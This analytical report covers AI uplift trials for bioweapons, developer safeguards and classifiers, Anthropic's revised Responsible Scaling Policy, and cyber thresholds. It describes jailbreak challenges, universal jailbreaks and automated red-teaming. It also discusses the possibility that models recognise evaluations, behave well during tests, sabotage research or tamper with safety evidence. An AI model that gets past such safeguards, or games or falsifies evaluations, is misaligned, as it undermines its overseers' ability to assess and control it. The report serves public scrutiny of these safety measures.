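Anthropic ran its own trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had the model with its safeguards removed. The average plan scored 25% without the model and 63% with it. From the unrounded scores, Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of five or more a significant additional risk. The result was just inside the acceptable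 range, but the groups were so small that the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten participants.

In its *System card* for Opus 4, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI also took a cautious approach in July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but still treated it as High. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

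### What novices managed in a laboratory

A plan that scores well may still fail in the laboratory. To find out how often, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

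Each participant worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless material. Participants received safety training, a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they did not need, but nobody taught them the techniques.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The result therefore depends on nine people, and one more success in the model group would have given both groups the same number of successes.

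The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval implies a success rate with models between about 1.6% and 17%. At the upper end, models would add about 107 successes for every 1,000 novices who tried. A tripling of the success rate is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is quite possible. Hong and colleagues calculate they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

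Hong and colleagues later pooled all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). The model put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because the analysis was not part of the original plan. The analysis found no build-up of gains across tasks and put the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32. If three tasks were independent and each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success in all three would be 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

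People with models did get further. On 21 of the 22 recorded steps, more people succeeded with models than without, a trend that Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also stresses. These 21 results are not independent, though, because anyone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner.

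The chat transcripts help explain the uneven results. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but on a DNA assembly task the models frequently gave them the wrong sequences and supplies. The model group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to choose correctly. Joe Torres, a senior author, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and those who used the models most were no better at growing cells.

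The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so the trial probably overstates what a novice could do alone. But it probably understates what people could do with the models of late 2026, because it used models from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

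### What novices managed on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested the same question without laboratory work and found a much larger effect. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.5 times. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

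On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, above the experts' 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices sometimes made the results worse. Models gave no gain on only one task set, a long virology exercise in which the group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that exercise, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the models' advantage, which was finding the right literature. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks came from quicker searching.

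They also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the tasks were test questions, many of them close to ordinary biology, and participants who gave no sign of difficulty may never have triggered a safeguard. But the result shows that safeguards did little to stop novices from getting expert-level answers about biology.

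Together, the two studies suggest that novices who use a model gain much more knowledge than laboratory skill. Models therefore probably lower the expertise barrier, but the trial suggests that, as of mid-2025, they had done little to reduce the need for laboratory skill.

### "Cannot rule it out"

Sceptics argue that getting a good answer from a model is far from making a weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, stresses in Hindustan Times that having the right genetic material is not the same as having a working virus. On this view, four successes against five is about what one would expect if models made no difference, and the alarm is based on written tests. Developers reverse the burden of proof and ask whether they can rule out serious help from models. They cannot, because the interval extends to 2.62.

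The developers' question is the better one for deciding on safeguards, because refusing some requests does far less harm than being wrong about a weapon that could kill thousands. But it is a poor guide to the size of the danger. "We cannot rule it out" describes the limits of a company's tests, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. The doubt also has no end point, because a trial large enough to settle it would be expensive and out of date by the time it finished.

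Some experts who test models for the companies are more worried. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises their accounts to the New York Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan that he had not asked about, and that the safeguards its developer added afterwards were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman's account is good evidence that the safeguards failed at the time, but he is a specialist who could judge the answers, and his account does not show whether a novice could have acted on them.

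The developer Reflection interpreted weak evidence in the opposite way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which 20 novices were asked to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Ten used Reflection's own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because no group worked without a model. At most, it could show whether Beam adds anything to what Kimi K3 already provides, and even that is doubtful with ten people per group and one extreme result. Reflection had begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they were still at an early stage.

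### Mythos 5 and the second threshold

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available to vetted partners. By then, Anthropic's next hard decision concerned experts rather than CB-1. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident that the model passed CB-1, but that it would assume so unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary.

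It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against that judgement came from a crop protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with someone skilled in using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

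Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams is a small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five (3 of the 15 possible pairs). There was also no round without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The graders' estimate of time saved is more impressive, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

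The case against CB-2 rested mainly on the model's failures. It combined published ideas well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it sometimes noticed a flaw in a request but carried on anyway. In a separate trial, five teams planned a catastrophic attack, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Every plan had critical gaps. In the chemical tests, the model gave more help to users with more expertise. This fits the laboratory trial, in which novices could not spot the models' mistakes, and suggests that trials with novices may miss the people whom models help most.

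Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reworded its threshold, which had been about assisting expert-backed teams. The finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the old threshold. The model falls short of the new one because it helps such teams but does not replace a specialist.

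Anthropic judged that Fable 5 did not meet the CB-2 threshold, but this made less practical difference than it might seem, because the model already had new classifiers that restrict advanced biology. For models that meet the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses. If Fable 5 had met it, Anthropic would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to new weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

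Anthropic reached the same verdict on later models, treating Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July. In September it did the same for Opus 5.5 and said more firmly that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

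| Model | Date | Threshold for known weapons | Threshold for new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Not reached |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but close |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
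| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Reached | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |

### Classifiers and their cost

Once a developer treats a threshold as reached, it relies mainly on classifiers for protection. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, which it generates from a written set of rules. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to decide whether an answer in those conversations was dangerous. The reasoning model needs more computation for each conversation, but it runs on only a small share of them.

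In early 2025, Anthropic published its first measurements of the classifiers, which cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by about 24%. In a public challenge that February, 339 people attacked the system, and four of them got through all eight levels within days. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different questions. Universal jailbreaks matter most for weapons because a long project needs hundreds of answers. By January 2026, Anthropic had a version that wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks had uncovered one serious weakness in it.

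Refusals of harmless requests affect some users much more than others. At an average rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million harmless conversations a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Most would come from biologists, doctors and students, whose questions resemble the forbidden ones, so a working virologist may meet refusals far more often than the average of one in 2,000.

With Fable 5, this drawback became much more visible. Besides the classifiers that block help with known weapons, the model has a broader set that flags advanced biology in general. When these flag a request in Anthropic's apps, it goes to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Flagged requests through the API are blocked by default. Anthropic admits that it prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biological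 questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. Falling back to an older model is still a better compromise than refusing, because a student with a harmless question usually gets a good answer, though a researcher who needs the newest model's abilities does not.

### The layers behind the classifiers

Trusted access is meant for those researchers. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its filters, and in June 2026 it was introducing a programme to give vetted users with specific beneficial projects access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Access then depends on who is asking rather than on what they ask, which creates new weak points, since someone could steal an approved account or an approved user could have bad intentions.

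Developers also review conversations after they take place. A month of questions from one account may look suspicious even if each question looks harmless, and these reviews can use slower methods than a filter that must answer within a second. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, which gives it time for such checks. Later review cannot take back an answer, but because a weapon takes months to build, banning the account or alerting the authorities can still interrupt the project if the user has not already obtained everything needed.

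Developers pay outsiders to find holes in these safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten test questions on biology and chemistry. Such bug bounties bring in more varied attackers than a company could employ, but their results depend on who takes part. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong or the prize may be too small. Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. Meeting that goal would let the company test each change to a classifier before release, instead of waiting for outsiders to attack it. It would still need the bounties to find attacks its staff had not thought of.

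None of these measures helps if someone steals the weights. ASL-3 security therefore includes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights of a large model are big files, so slower copying means a thief has to go unnoticed for longer. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level comes from many users getting past the safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this.

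That argument is sound for known weapons and novices, but much weaker for new weapons. The most likely makers of new weapons are well-funded teams, some backed by states, and one stolen copy of the model would be enough for them. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, though it does not believe such states are currently making this a priority. For CB-2, it recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but does not promise to reach that level alone. The fourth level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

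### Models that anyone can download

Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published their weights, so nobody has to steal them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes tests of several such models. Her team found that the models' abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Account reviews and trusted access also do not apply to downloaded copies.

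The marginal-risk argument behind OpenAI's clause about rivals therefore applies here too. The filters on a closed model such as Fable 5 mainly limit access to whatever abilities it still has beyond those of open models. The gap is probably widest in the advanced research that CB-2 covers, which is a good reason to restrict those abilities even as older ones spread. For known weapons, the safeguards still stop people who lack the skill or patience to run an open model, and these may be the people who most need a model's help.

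Guerra also points out that information is one early step toward an attack, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, then build, test and release the weapon. RAND therefore recommends obstacles at every stage, including ones that AI developers do not control, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

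## Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its whole Responsible Scaling Policy around the idea that one company's restraint achieves less when others supply the same abilities. OpenAI included this idea only in a clause about rivals.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment applied regardless of what its competitors did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

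### The argument about rivals

Anthropic reasons that society's risk from AI depends on all developers together, so one company can make its own models safe without reducing that risk much. If a careful developer pauses until its safeguards are ready while others keep training and releasing models with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

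Whether the conclusion follows depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. In a hypothetical case, a careful developer adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe and its rivals add 5, for a total of about 7. A pause removes the 2 points, but the rivals may gain staff and customers from it and add more risk. The pause lowers the total if their contribution grows to 6 and raises it if their contribution grows to 8. Anthropic does not estimate this response in the policy. It also leaves out effects that favor pausing. A pause by a leading company might push a government to act, and a company that keeps racing gives its rivals a reason to race.

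### Four thresholds, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sets out its plans in a table with one column for itself and one for the industry. In shortened form, the current version reads:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
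| Help with new biological or chemical weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests, stronger red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

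The policy has no threshold for customers using a model for cyberattacks, although Anthropic runs extra cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5. It has no threshold for job losses either.

The gap between the columns is widest for automated research. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons, but it writes that it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research. At that level, it recommends that a developer be able to stop even its chief executive from misusing the models. It also recommends that analysts consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence in a safety assessment, because AI systems may by then do much of the work behind it.

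Anthropic now considers the lists of controls behind its AI Safety Levels too rigid for future models and uses the levels only to describe protections already in place. A "strong argument" is more flexible and resembles a safety case, but for now the developer that makes the argument also judges it. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

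### When AI research counts as automated

Several of the strictest rules in the policy start when Anthropic concludes that AI has automated or dramatically accelerated AI research, since every other danger could then arrive quickly. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if either of two things is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
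- AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. In a normal year, developers train with 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of it, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one. Because each year's gain multiplies the previous year's, the result is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

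This standard is demanding because AI can probably speed up work on algorithms more easily than it can speed up building data centres. If computing power still grew threefold in a year and algorithms improved twice as fast, the total gain would be 27-fold (3 × 3²), which is only 1.5 times the normal rate (27 = 9^1.5). To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to make three years of progress in one (3 × 3³). A company could therefore double what each researcher produces and still be well short of the threshold.

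The doubled rate must also exceed both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its old speed, and AI tools brought it back to that speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. It reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but a company could come to depend on AI systems for half its progress without crossing it. The risk that those systems sabotage their research would then fall under the threshold for misaligned systems.

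An expectation is enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic could conclude in November 2026 that it had crossed it based on models it had not yet built (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, citing a company filing).

### Risk Reports and the people who check them

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The report covers the company's position as a whole, unlike a system card. For each threat, staff describe what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. They must also list noteworthy cases where practice departed from the previous report. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model it has started using poses significantly greater risks of misalignment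 or automated research than it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Staff must describe the risk in absolute terms, even where rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution look small. Anthropic may still point to rivals' models to justify going ahead when risk is high across the industry, but it must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

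The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each report and any decisions that follow from it. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust, a body independent of Anthropic's investors, appoints some of the company's directors. It can also demand an external review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. However, it has no general veto over releases, and Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major role".

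External reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and an income that does not depend entirely on AI companies. Anthropic asks them to publish their view within 30 days, including whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may criticise the company freely but must not disclose its confidential information.

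A review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic can now cross that threshold through the pace of its research, while the duty to bring in reviewers depends on a particular model. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, although it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short. Read strictly, the policy would let Anthropic postpone compulsory review until it labeled a model highly capable. Anthropic had already invited outside reviewers by November, so this gap matters more for future reports than for past ones.

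### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them conditional on what its competitors do. If it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as needed until it does. If a single competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

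The most likely situation falls between these cases. If two other companies are close behind Anthropic, one careful and one careless, then Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Uncertainty has the same effect, because each promise requires clear or strong evidence about companies that keep their best models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but nobody can hold it to that.

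### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in less than five months. In version 3.1 (2 April), it defined doubled progress by the models' capabilities instead of researchers' productivity, and stated that it remained free to pause where no rule required it to. Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Trust its powers over external review, and version 3.3 (26 May) introduced the new wording for novel biological weapons.

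Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is the latest known version. It specifies that constant or slowing progress would not cross the research threshold, no matter how much AI had contributed. Anthropic also promised to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. However, an unredacted copy is now guaranteed to fewer employees, with a minimum of 200, whereas previously everyone with regular clearance saw one. Anthropic made this change to protect its most sensitive information as the company grew, but it also relies on the employees who see the unredacted copy to object if the public version is misleading.

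Over these months, Anthropic made the threshold for new biological weapons harder to cross, and in some respects the one for automated research too, just as its models were approaching both. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites a limit it is about to reach. However, Anthropic still declared the automated research threshold crossed four months after last changing its wording.

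### A broken promise or an honest one

Promises are useful because other people plan around them. Employees may have joined Anthropic, and legislators may have held back from regulating it, partly because it had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe. The promise mattered most for a situation in which stopping would be expensive and rivals would not stop. Anthropic withdrew the promise before such a situation arose, because it thought one might. On this view, anyone who relied on the old promise can no longer do so and has reason to discount the new ones, which the board can also change after consulting the Trust.

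In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on decisions to release models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make good arguments but then decides for itself which arguments are good. He sympathises with a company that cannot name every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if it cannot name any. He also objects that Anthropic does not treat the Roadmap's goals as hard commitments.

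The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, by contrast cautiously supports the new policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. A false promise of a pause could do real damage if governments relied on it and made no plans of their own. GovAI also values the new reports and goals for their transparency, though both rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

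GovAI is right that an empty promise is worse than none. But Anthropic's doubts about whether it would have kept its promise are a weak excuse for withdrawing it, because keeping it was partly up to Anthropic. The company could also have retained an unconditional promise to pause briefly and made only longer pauses depend on what rivals do.

The history of the ASL-3 safeguards counts against the switch to public goals as well. Anthropic cites them as evidence that publishing a target forces a company to get difficult work done, but the earlier policy also barred Anthropic from releasing a model over the threshold until the safeguards were ready. That is a much stronger incentive than the embarrassment of missing a goal.

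### How the public goals have fared

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of safety goals with target dates. It began in February 2026 with eight goals. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. The outcomes below come from the current Roadmap and from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed, changed or dropped.

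| Goal set in February | Target date | Anthropic's verdict by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed, with later goals "broadly achieved" |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed, with no goal to follow it |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
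| Beat the bug bounties at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI examine them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make many basic improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with more areas added |

The best result is in red-teaming, where Anthropic compared an automated system with its bug bounties on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic has not yet published the detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell how much dangerous help the successful attacks produced. The system would also be valuable to a thief, because it can outperform the best bounty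 hunters within two days.

The security projects show both the strengths and the limits of self-grading. Anthropic wanted to find out what its work would cost if it ran on networks cut off from the outside, with matching physical security. Ten days before the first deadline, it moved the date from 15 May to 30 September to make faster progress on ordinary security, which was probably sensible. In October, it judged the substance of the goal "broadly achieved", although it had not concentrated on the physical controls. Readers can question that judgement only because Anthropic published the details. A second project produced a working prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model.

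Anthropic's weakest result was on alignment. The company had planned to check its training data and models systematically against Claude's Constitution, its description of how its models should behave. It did many of these checks, and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) became an important part of its assessments. But it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. On 19 October, after the target date, it retired the goal without setting another. Three weeks later, when the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment, it declared the research threshold crossed.

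Anthropic added two policy goals that month, the first stricter than the second. It promised a proposal on embedded outside evaluators by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027, it will publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one.

### What the August Risk Report adds

The *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August gives a practical example of a "strong argument". Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into numbered claims, so critics can challenge individual steps. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons, each of which supports a weaker conclusion on its own. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each lead it to consider such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately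 harmful training and the way it trained the models in question each support only "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate reasons can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. In an invented example, four independent reasons that each cut the odds of the conclusion being wrong to a quarter would together cut them to 1/256 of their starting value. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine several of the reasons at once, leaving the combined argument little better than its best single reason. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but cannot count as independent.

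This is more useful than a statement that a model has not reached a threshold, and it gave outsiders a specific claim to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. The new policy therefore lets outsiders learn more about Anthropic's risks, but gives them fewer commitments to hold the company to when it decides how to respond.

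Anthropic has since delayed training a model without a binding promise to do so. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and said that no incident had forced the delay. The delay of at least six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required, but it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause at least briefly, whatever its rivals did.

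## Cyberattacks: rising capability and restricted release, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for help with cyberattacks, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not. In 2026 both companies nonetheless offered their strongest hacking models only to selected customers, mostly people who defend software and networks. They reason that defenders can use these models to repair software before attackers get anything as good. Success depends as much on how quickly people write and install repairs as on how well the companies guard the models.

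### Two thresholds at OpenAI, none at Anthropic

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. (A hardened target is one whose owners have closed unneeded ways in and added layers of protection.) The main worry at this level is volume, since a gang with enough skilled people to attack ten companies a year could attack a hundred with such a model.

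OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating, and a model has to meet only one. The first is met if the model can, without human intervention, find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is met if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI does not define "many", so the rating remains a matter of judgement.

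Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks in its threshold table. Anthropic wants the policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to research on social effects and to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do. It deals with legal requirements in separate documents. The threshold for automated research covers cyberattacks only indirectly, through its recommendation on state-backed attackers. In practice, Anthropic handles cyber risk model by model, through restricted release, classifiers such as those on Fable 5, and rules for reporting the flaws its models find.

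Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost five months before OpenAI rated any model Critical, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Without a threshold, outsiders have no rule against which to check the decision. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, by contrast, anyone could look up what the company had said it would do at that level.

### Evidence up to May 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists this as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign of its kind and says Claude automated 80 to 90% of the operations. That figure is Anthropic's estimate of the amount of work Claude did, not its difficulty. People still made the main decisions, and Claude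 sometimes reported false findings. Even so, the attackers were willing to give a commercial model most of the work in a real operation.

OpenAI first applied its High threshold for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. As with biology, it did so as a precaution. It announced a trusted-access pilot for security work at the same time, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

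Estimates of GPT-5.3-Codex's ability depend heavily on how much computing the testers allowed. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a budget of ten million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the figure rose to 10.5 hours. The lower figure probably understates the threat, because an attacker with money can pay for the larger budget.

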